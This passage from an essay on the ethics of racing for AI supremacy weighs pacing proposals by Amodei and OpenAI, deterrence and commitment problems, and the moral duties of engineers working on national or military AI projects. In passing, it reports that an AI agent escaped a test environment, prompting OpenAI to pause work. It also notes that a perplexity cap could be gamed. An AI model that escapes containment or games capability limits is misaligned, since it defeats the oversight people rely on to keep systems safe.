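The article borrows several limits from the ethics of war. Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in urgent cases. The attacker may not annex territory or change the regime. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and it must stop when the coalition confirms that the threat is gone.

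These limits make the proposal much easier to defend than one country's attack on its rival. The ban also applies to the enforcers, so they cannot use it to take the lead, and they would be preventing a danger to everyone. However, the article lets a member act on its own reading of the evidence, and another member can complain about misuse only through a procedure that the United States and China control. The article also permits attacks on countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer would extend it to a research project. The moral case is stronger than the legal one, since a country that endangers everybody cannot reasonably demand that nobody stop it.

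### When the emergency never ends

Nuclear deterrence shows how long an emergency measure can last. Each nuclear power protects itself by threatening the kind of attack Walzer condemned at Dresden, on a far larger scale. "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition," he wrote in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He was uneasy about the policy but defended it, arguing that "we threaten evil in order not to do it".

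The theologian Paul Ramsey, whom Walzer discusses, compared threats against cities to tying babies to the bumpers of cars. This might prevent accidents by making drivers extremely careful, but nobody would think it an acceptable way to make roads safe. Walzer answers that the babies would suffer from being tied there, whereas people living under a nuclear threat can mostly forget about it. That is true on an ordinary day, but it would not help them if deterrence failed. A threat to sabotage remote data centres is better in this respect, because it does not hold civilians hostage unless the conflict escalates.

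Deterrence has also outlasted the emergency that produced it. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, yet the United States and Russia still have thousands of warheads each. Each country's arsenal gives the other a new reason to keep its own, since neither wants to disarm while the other can attack.

Supremacy in AI would be even harder to give up than the Allied bombing of cities. The Allies could have stopped the bombing at any time after 1942, and their ability to do it would have mattered less once the war was over. A decisive strategic advantage would still threaten other countries after the danger from China had passed, and the winner could always say that a new rival might appear. The emergency argument can excuse temporary measures, so it justifies a short sprint to keep up with a dangerous rival far better than it justifies permanent power over everyone.

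In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war. But the court could not decide whether it would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence, in which the very survival of a State" was at stake. The judges split 7–7 on this part, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, passed it with his casting vote. Three of the seven who opposed it did so because they thought nuclear weapons were always unlawful.

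The opinion gives advocates of racing some support, because the court left open whether a state's survival could justify almost anything. But the court was discussing self-defence by a state close to destruction, and a state that is ahead and wants to stay there is in a very different position. Bedjaoui wrote separately that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival above all other considerations, especially the survival of humanity.

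The court also agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations. A state that cites an AI emergency to justify racing would have a similar moral duty to work to end that emergency, including by offering its rivals terms that would make its own race unnecessary.

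## Is there a way to lead in AI that others could accept?

A government can offer its rivals terms for ending a race without first giving up its lead. Many positions lie between seeking supremacy and having no lead at all, from a modest advantage under inspection to a joint project that several countries own. People abroad might accept some of these even if they were equals with the power to refuse.

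### Preventing dominance and seeking it

A state may want to be strong in AI to prevent any country from dominating the world, or to dominate it itself. Every country could share the first aim, since all of them achieve it if nobody dominates. If the United States only wants to keep China from dominating the world, it has no reason to widen its lead once China cannot do so, and it should welcome a reliable deal that prevents either country from dominating. A state that wanted dominance for itself would have to give up that aim under the same deal. Bauschard similarly says that democracies need enough capability to deter attack and defend themselves, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

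A state that wants a safe margin in AI can look identical from outside to one that wants supremacy, because both build data centres, guard their methods and restrict a rival's access to chips. For example, Anthropic argues in a policy paper about 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid "squandering our advantage" by making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A government could follow that advice with either aim.

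In 1907, Eyre Crowe, an official in the British Foreign Office, wrote a memorandum about Germany's growing navy. He could not tell whether Germany was deliberately seeking supremacy or drifting towards it without a plan, but he concluded that the danger to Britain was the same either way. He also thought that other countries tolerated Britain's own supremacy at sea only because British policy served most of their interests, above all their independence. Germans had less reason to accept this supremacy, because the British navy could stop their trade, as it did from 1914.

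Outsiders can look for actions that would do little to hinder a state that wants to prevent dominance but would hinder it a lot if it wants to dominate. One example is telling rivals about flaws in their computer networks, which protects them and removes a way to attack them. Another is leaving their nuclear deterrents alone. The best evidence is what a state does when it is comfortably ahead, as the United States already is in computing power. But a state could show restraint only until it was strong enough to dominate, so other countries need to know what it has bound itself to do as well as what it seems to want.

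### Five tests

For a lead to be acceptable, the leading state should pass at least five tests:

- It shows that a more capable system is safe before going ahead with it, because people abroad share the danger and could not undo a disaster.
- Other countries can check that it is keeping to its limits. Otherwise a rival has little reason to slow down, and everyone else has only the leader's word.
- Countries outside the race have a real say, which means that their objections can change the limits. A government that listens politely and then does what it had already planned has not given them one.
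- The benefits reach people abroad whether or not their governments support the leader. A country that could lose its medicines by voting the wrong way would be less free for having received them.
- The leader cannot easily cancel the arrangement, because a state that can drop its commitments once it is strong enough has given other countries little protection.

Safety alone would not be enough, since a state could pass that test perfectly and still dominate everyone.

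### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September 2026 essay makes the most concrete of the recent proposals. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' legal support to do this. The United States and other democracies would also coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

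Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He does not want to halt training.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself. Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It probably chose the shorter waiting period because a company that waits alone falls behind those that don't. The difference supports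 Amodei's case for a law, but it also suggests that companies will show little restraint while they are still competing.

His plan does well on safety, and fairly well on checks if governments make the evaluators compulsory. It does less for countries outside the race, because the three steps give countries without leading AI companies no defined say over the limits. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* makes a related complaint about his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It objects that he sees cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies, which would use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

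China has its own reason to object. The November essay says the United States should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. To a Chinese official, this could sound like a request to accept both inspections and second place. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently second. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat would be easier to defend if its purpose were to secure limits on both countries rather than to keep China behind.

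A country can also use its lead to bargain. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Its report follows a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to prepare for international pacing. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which presents the same plan, also recommends extending the American lead to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations. That is a reasonable use of a lead if the government is willing to give up some of it. It could show this by saying in advance which export controls it would lift in return for which inspections. If it kept delaying an offer to gain more leverage, it would be hard to distinguish from a government seeking supremacy.

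### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that keeping people in control of the future is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

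Shared rules would protect careful companies from losing out. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal for limits does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The proposal leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should go, without explaining how eight billion people would make that decision.

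Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this score misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a company could stay under a perplexity limit while its systems became much more powerful, and inspectors would have trouble proving it.

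Even a limit that everyone obeyed would not rule out supremacy, because it would measure AI against people, not against other countries' AI. American systems might reach the limit while everyone else's were far below it, and the United States could then have a decisive advantage without breaking any rule. The limit would still help, since rivals could catch up while the leader waited. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman named too much concentration of power as one of the two. OpenAI says in its post that commercial competition helps to prevent this, but competition among American companies would not protect Brazil from the American government.

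### A gift to China?

Some critics think any slowdown gives too much away. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win the AI race: reaching superintelligence first, or making the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and change) that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspections and checkpoints would slow work on superintelligence, and a company cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. China is already ahead in open-weight models, and people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months.

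The worry about superintelligence depends on the size of the American lead, which is large in computing power. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China. But the lead would eventually disappear if American companies slowed down while Chinese companies faced no limits. That is a good reason to make a long slowdown conditional on what China does, but a much weaker reason to refuse a short one.

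Leavy's point about open models poses a harder problem for anyone who wants an acceptable lead. A Kenyan hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the American or Chinese government later decides to stop sharing it. But nobody can take the model back if it turns out to help people make biological weapons. The safety test and the test of lasting benefits therefore conflict for the most dangerous systems. The case for letting everyone keep a copy is much stronger for a model that reads X-rays.

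### Who should set the pace?

Other critics accept that AI should slow down but do not want AI companies to decide how. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is currently winning the commercial race. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, and argues that if they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they worked beside, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts.

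Karpf is right that a company should not be able to dismiss the people who check on it. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this objection by asking Congress to make evaluators compulsory, though evaluators could still hope for jobs at the companies they check. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz supports both points. California could then set stricter rules than Washington, but Kenya would have no such power.

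So far the American government has mostly left AI companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, technology executives signed a White House accord that includes internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the commitments as voluntary, though the administration is considering giving them legal force.

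A strict American law would satisfy Karpf better than the accord does, but one government would still set the pace for everyone. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, a group of democracies cannot govern them alone. It proposes a UN General Assembly process on verifying limits to frontier AI, before the next major leap in capability. The states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would have a central part in setting testing and reporting standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

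This plan would do much more than Amodei's for countries outside the race. Its weakness is that the United States and China would have to obey the certifying body, and neither has agreed to. But a standards process could begin without them, and it would at least show what the rest of the world is asking for.

In September 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its four guardrails are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check on developers, and AI serves good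 purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

The G20 includes China, India, Brazil and the African Union, so a compact among its members would have broader support than one among democracies. But none of the four guardrails limits how much power one country may have over the others, so a state with a decisive strategic advantage could respect them all. The British government words the first as "AI does what we want", and people in countries such as Kenya might ask whether "we" includes them.

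### Sharing the benefits, or the project

Amodei's earlier plan for a coalition of democracies would give a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition, making the benefits a reward for loyalty. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, has a better design in this respect because AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the good of humanity in general. Suppose a company promised a fifth of its profits above 1% of world output, and then earned 2%. It would owe about $220 billion a year, or $27 for every person on earth. Companies have more reason to sign now than later, because they give up little by promising while nobody knows which of them, if any, will earn that much. But a court would have to enforce the promise, and the leading state's government could tell its courts not to.

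A joint project could share control as well as money. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would develop advanced AI, while its members forbade such work everywhere else and shared the benefits. That would end the race, but the consortium would then hold decisive power.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a looser model. In 1964, when the United States led the world in satellites, it set up Intelsat with other countries to run a global communications network. The United States had about 61% of the votes at first, but under the permanent agreement, which came into force in 1973, no member could cast more than 40%. The Americans accepted less control in return for a single network that other countries would help to pay for and use.

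Intelsat is an encouraging example of a leader giving up control while keeping its lead. But it did not bring in the main rival, the Soviet Union, which set up its own network. The stakes were also lower than they are with AI. If the United States had broken its agreements, other countries might have paid more for telephone calls, but they would not have lost their independence.

### Promises from a state that will soon be too strong

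Most of these arrangements depend on the leading state keeping its promises after it has become much stronger. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, as the treaty allowed. During an intelligence explosion, a state might go from a modest lead to supremacy in six months.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows why such promises may fail even if both sides want peace. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it but loses 10 in the war, so fighting is worth 40 to each. One state is about to become supreme and promises the other state half the prize, worth 50. If the other state sees an 80% chance that the leader will keep its word, the promise is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, the same as fighting. If it trusts the leader any less, it does better to attack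 while it still can. Both states would prefer a promise that was certain to be kept, but the leader has no way to guarantee it.

The leader can make its offer more credible by handing over something now that the other state would still have if the promise failed. If *p* is the chance that the leader keeps its promise and *f* is the value of this fallback, the other state has no reason to attack as long as

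50*p* + (1 − *p*)*f* ≥ 40.

| Chance that the leader keeps its promise | Fallback the other state needs |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0 |
| 65% | 21 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 20% | 38 |
| 0% | 40 |

Even a state with no trust in the leader needs a fallback of only 40, which is less than the leader was willing to promise. But the fallback has to be something the leader could not take back later, such as AI good enough for self-defence or a nuclear deterrent that would survive an attack. A leader that shared power in this way could keep its lead, but it would give up supremacy because it would no longer have a decisive strategic advantage over its rival.

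The calculation is also unfair to weak countries. Kenya could not win a war against a superpower, so fighting is worth nothing to it and the formula gives it no fallback. A leader can use the formula to work out how to keep a strong rival from attacking, but not what it owes to countries too weak to threaten it. Those countries have at least as good a claim to protection, since they have fewer ways to protect themselves.

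Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a similar problem inside countries in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). When nineteenth-century elites feared a revolution, they could promise to help the poor, but would have had little reason to keep the promise once the threat had passed. Giving poor people the vote was more convincing because it gave them the power to defend their gains. Britain gave the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884, and no later government took it back. By this reasoning, other countries should ask for a share of power over AI while the leader still needs something from them, rather than settle for a promise of generosity later.

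One way to share power is to require several governments to agree before anyone can use the most capable systems. When Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles between 1959 and 1963, a British officer held one key and an American officer held another, and neither could launch a missile alone. Engineers might build similar locks into AI chips. The country hosting the chips could still seize them and try to break the locks, so it would be safer to keep some of the data centres in other countries.

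The leader could also go on depending on other countries, as the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its best chips. This dependence gives those countries influence over it that no treaty does. Moving the whole industry to America would be a sensible precaution in case of a war over Taiwan, but it would remove one of the few checks on American supremacy. A leader that wanted its position to be acceptable could make more chips at home and leave the machine-making to the Dutch. Kenya has no such machines to withhold. Its best chance of a say is for countries that do have something the leader needs to supply it only if the others get seats too.

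## What do scientists and engineers owe a national AI project?

The leading state also needs the skill of the people who build advanced AI. Each of them can ask what a national project is for and whether to work on it. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs faced the same choice and made it in different ways.

### The Manhattan Project scientists

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, helped write the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the danger. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) calls German research "the main motivation" of the American scientists who pushed for the project. A few people refused to join from the start, including Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission.

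Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had been working in Britain, moved to Los Alamos early in 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. But he explains in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he stayed for most of the year because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut to the bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he resigned. Security officers had a thick file accusing him of spying. They conceded that it was worthless, but still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving.

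Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Rotblat later said that the reason others most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. He believed that most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Richard Feynman, who had also joined because of Germany, said long afterwards that he "simply didn't think" and never reconsidered when Germany was defeated.

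Others stayed and tried to change how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 James Franck, Szilard and five colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory proposed demonstrating it in the desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. They warned that without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration. They also warned that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

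Four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, could suggest no demonstration of the atomic bomb that was likely to end the war (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*). In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms that were public and detailed (Szilard, 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*). They argued that America's lead in atomic power brought with it an "obligation of restraint".

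Neither document prevented the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Truman probably never saw the petition. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that they used the lists to retaliate. The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak publicly. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead.

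Rotblat's resignation did not delay the bomb either, but it freed him to move into medical physics and help found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

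A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models for classified work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and defeat "our autocratic adversaries", but he would not permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Kanchwala (2026), in *'We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their Request'*, quotes him as saying the company "cannot in good conscience" comply. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

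In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington, relying on a different rule, voted two to one to uphold the government's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

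Anthropic's refusal was narrower than it may sound. Its limit on surveillance protected Americans but not, for example, Kenyans, and neither that limit nor the other would stop a government from using Claude to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Google accepted the Pentagon's terms in April 2026, although about 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. The contract says Google's AI "should not be used" to watch Americans on a mass scale, or in autonomous weapons that people do not properly supervise. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent months trying to prevent the deal, resigned and published his account (Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). A Google director also resigned, saying management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).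 In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori left over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

### A duty to serve

Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska think such protesters have forgotten what they owe. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), they argue that government money and military research built Silicon Valley, and that its engineers got rich under the protection of the American state. In their view, those engineers therefore have a duty to help defend it, but many of the best have spent their careers on advertising and photo-sharing apps. Karp and Zamiska accept that Americans should argue about whether to go to war, but they think soldiers who are already in danger should get the best software, just as they should get the best rifles.

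Karp has an interest in the conclusion because he runs Palantir, which sells software to the military and took over work on Maven after Google left. His argument still has some force. It resembles McMahan's view that citizens owe their nation something out of fair play. An engineer who relies on the armed forces for protection but thinks nobody should ever work for them needs to explain why that is fair.

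However, engineers can repay a debt to their country in more than one way. They pay taxes, and they could also serve by securing hospital networks or testing AI systems for dangerous flaws. The debt also has moral limits. Soldiers owe their country more obedience than engineers do, yet a soldier must refuse an order to shoot prisoners, and many countries with conscription excuse conscientious objectors.

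Nobody can repay a debt with something that belongs to someone else. If an engineer owes America her help, she may repay it by helping the country defend itself, but not by helping it gain power over Brazil, because that power isn't hers to give. The duty to serve is therefore a reasonable argument for work that lets a country keep up with its rivals, but a poor one for work on AI supremacy. The same argument would also give Chinese engineers a duty to serve their government, since it paid for many of their degrees.

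### Complicity

If a national project is wrong, the people who work on it may share the blame. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied raids on Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that no single airman made a noticeable difference to how many people died. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, hardly any airmen would be responsible for anything. Kutz argues that each is accountable because he intentionally took part in what the group did.

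In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They ask how bad the wrong was, how responsible the helper was for her own act, how much the act contributed, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Responsibility depends partly on whether she acted freely and on what she knew or should have known. They combine these roughly as follows:

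blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Responsibility multiplies every other factor in blame, so someone who could not have known what her work was for bears no blame, even if the project would have failed without her. But a person who wanted the wrong to happen can still deserve blame even if she contributed very little.

Suppose a government is using AI to seek supremacy, and that this is wrong. A researcher who invents a better training method contributes far more than the person who books her flights. If the researcher only wants to protect her country from China, she doesn't share the aim of dominating everyone, so Lepora and Goodin would blame her less than a colleague who does. On Kutz's view, she is still accountable if she knowingly takes part.

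The hardest part of judging AI researchers' responsibility is deciding what they knew, because the same model can be used to plan a vaccination campaign or an air strike, and secrecy may prevent its makers from learning how it is used. But as Turner writes, "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", and a researcher who knows that her employer has given up the right to ask can hardly claim ignorance.

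Lepora and Goodin also think complicity can be the right choice. Lepora worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran clinics for Rwandan refugees in Zaire in 1994. Men who had organised the genocide controlled the camps and diverted aid. The charity's French section withdrew, while other sections stayed longer because people were ill. Those who stayed gave killers some help, but they may still have been right to stay. An engineer might defend her work on a dubious project in a similar way, so she needs to know when that defence succeeds.

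### Someone else would do it

The philosopher Bernard Williams described an unemployed chemist, George, who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but he has a family to support, and if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the post. If only consequences matter, George should probably accept. Williams thought this answer overlooks the importance of George himself making the weapons.

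A researcher may excuse her work by saying that someone else would do it, much as a state may say that advanced AI is inevitable, but the researcher's claim is easier to check. The main evidence is how long her employer would need to replace her and how good the replacement would be. Suppose she resigns from a project three years before she would otherwise have left, and her replacement arrives after six months and is 90% as productive. The project loses half a year of her work and then a tenth of the remaining two and a half years, or 0.75 years in all, which is a quarter of what she would have contributed. If an equally good replacement could start immediately, the project would lose nothing.

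Top AI researchers are probably hard to replace. Turner guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing ten stars, or just its chief scientist Jeff Dean, might change its mind. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years because its researchers' skills are scarce. The excuse of being replaceable is becoming more plausible for other staff. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have weakened tech workers' leverage, and that companies think AI may be able to replace engineers.

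Companies were easier to replace than their best researchers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic ran out. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements about AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). But refusal can have effects years later. In March 2026 some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had pulled out of Maven eight years earlier.

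The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway is weakest when everybody uses it. If 100 people are able to do a job that needs 60, any one of them can truthfully say that refusing would change nothing, but if 41 refuse, the project stops. Even if a scientist really is replaceable, that shows only that her refusal would not prevent the harm. On Kutz's view, she is still accountable for taking part, just as an arms dealer is accountable for selling to a warlord who could have bought elsewhere.

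### Doing more good from inside

People who stay on a project often say they can influence it only if they are part of it, and that is sometimes true. The Franck committee could send its report to the War Department because its members worked on the bomb and knew what it would do. In 2026, Jeff Dean and other Google and OpenAI employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner, citing the New York Times, says the Google signatures made some Pentagon officials more wary of a deal with Google.

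The best evidence for this claim would be a decision that the insider changed, or at least one she has the authority to change. Turner applies this test to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis first tried to put DeepMind under a semi-independent board. Turner says he decided to rely on mutual trust and a role in decision-making only after Google refused. Hassabis and Dean had both pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner notes that the 2026 contract contained no binding limits, and concludes that if Hassabis's role gave him much influence, it would have achieved more.

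That challenge is fair, but it is not proof. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and outsiders cannot see the terms Google rejected. Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so some internal checks work.

An insider can test her claim by writing down in advance what would show that she had failed. Without this test, each compromise looks small next to the influence she hopes to have later, and her salary, shares and friendships give her reasons to keep hoping. Rotblat knew when to leave Los Alamos because he remembered why he had come. Turner thinks that people who signed the 2018 pledge should explain publicly how staying is consistent with it, admit that they no longer hold to it, or quit. Dean left Google a few weeks after Turner's essay appeared, though no public information links his departure to the deal.

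### Leaving it to elected governments

Oppenheimer's panel told the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb, then said that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems the bomb raised. Officials now say something similar about AI companies. In April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to index.vn's *Federal appeals court in Washington DC denies Anthropic request*.

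This is the best of the three justifications, because nobody elected Amodei or the staff of DeepMind. If a few hundred engineers could decide which wars a democracy may fight, voters could not take that power away from them.

Refusing to help with a policy is different from forbidding it. The American Medical Association tells doctors not to take part in executions, and some American states carry them out anyway. Even Thayer (2026), who takes the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may "decline its business". He objects to a supplier of vital technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Soldiers need to know that their software will not stop working in a battle, so a company or an engineer with objections should raise them openly and early. Secret sabotage would be much harder to defend than refusal, because the government could not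 look for another supplier and voters could not judge the reasons.

How much deference a government deserves also depends on how it made the decision. The case for deference is strongest if the legislature has debated the policy in public, the law covers it and courts can review it. Voters could not have approved the atomic bomb in 1945 because they did not know about it. Laws may also be older than the technology. Nolan reports that American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which amounts to mass surveillance that other laws seem to forbid. "Any lawful use" therefore includes uses Congress may never have considered.

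An engineer who disagrees with a project to defend the United States should usually accept that voters decided against her. But American voters have no authority over Kenyans, so an engineer who refuses to help dominate Kenya is not overriding a decision those voters had a right to make.

### Working for a country that is not one's own

Many AI researchers would have to make this choice in a foreign country. According to the research group MacroPolo, people with undergraduate degrees from China made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than people with American ones. Liguori, an Italian at DeepMind in London, ended up contributing to an American military programme without moving to America. Rotblat was in a similar position at Los Alamos. According to Portside, he took British citizenship only after the war.

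A foreign researcher owes something to the country where she lives, because she uses its roads and relies on its police. She has to obey its laws and should not betray secrets she freely agreed to keep. But Karp and Zamiska's argument from national membership hardly applies to her. She also has a special reason to refuse work on supremacy. A Kenyan engineer in California who helps America gain a decisive strategic advantage is helping put her own family and compatriots under its power.

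An engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual American work permit for skilled foreigners, may risk more by refusing the work than an American colleague would. She normally has 60 days after her job ends to find another employer or leave the country. It would be unfair to blame her as much for staying in the job, since on Lepora and Goodin's account, responsibility depends partly on how free a person is to refuse.

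The host country also has duties to the foreign scientists who work there. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military. In 1950 the American government accused him of being a communist. It kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme. A government may reasonably keep some secrets from foreigners, but it wrongs people when it treats their nationality as evidence of disloyalty, and it may lose them to a rival.

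### Between full service and resignation

An engineer who has doubts about a project can agree to work on it under conditions. She might work on AI that defends computer networks but refuse to work on disabling other countries' nuclear deterrents. She has to settle the conditions before she becomes dependent on the job, and she needs a way to find out whether her employer is keeping them. Turner drafted 25 pages of contract terms for Google with these needs in mind. A review body would check military contracts, and all AI staff would learn from a yearly report whenever managers overruled it. Google never adopted the plan. On secret military networks, outsiders may be unable to check whether even a good contract is being followed, so an engineer who cannot verify her conditions should assume that they may be broken.

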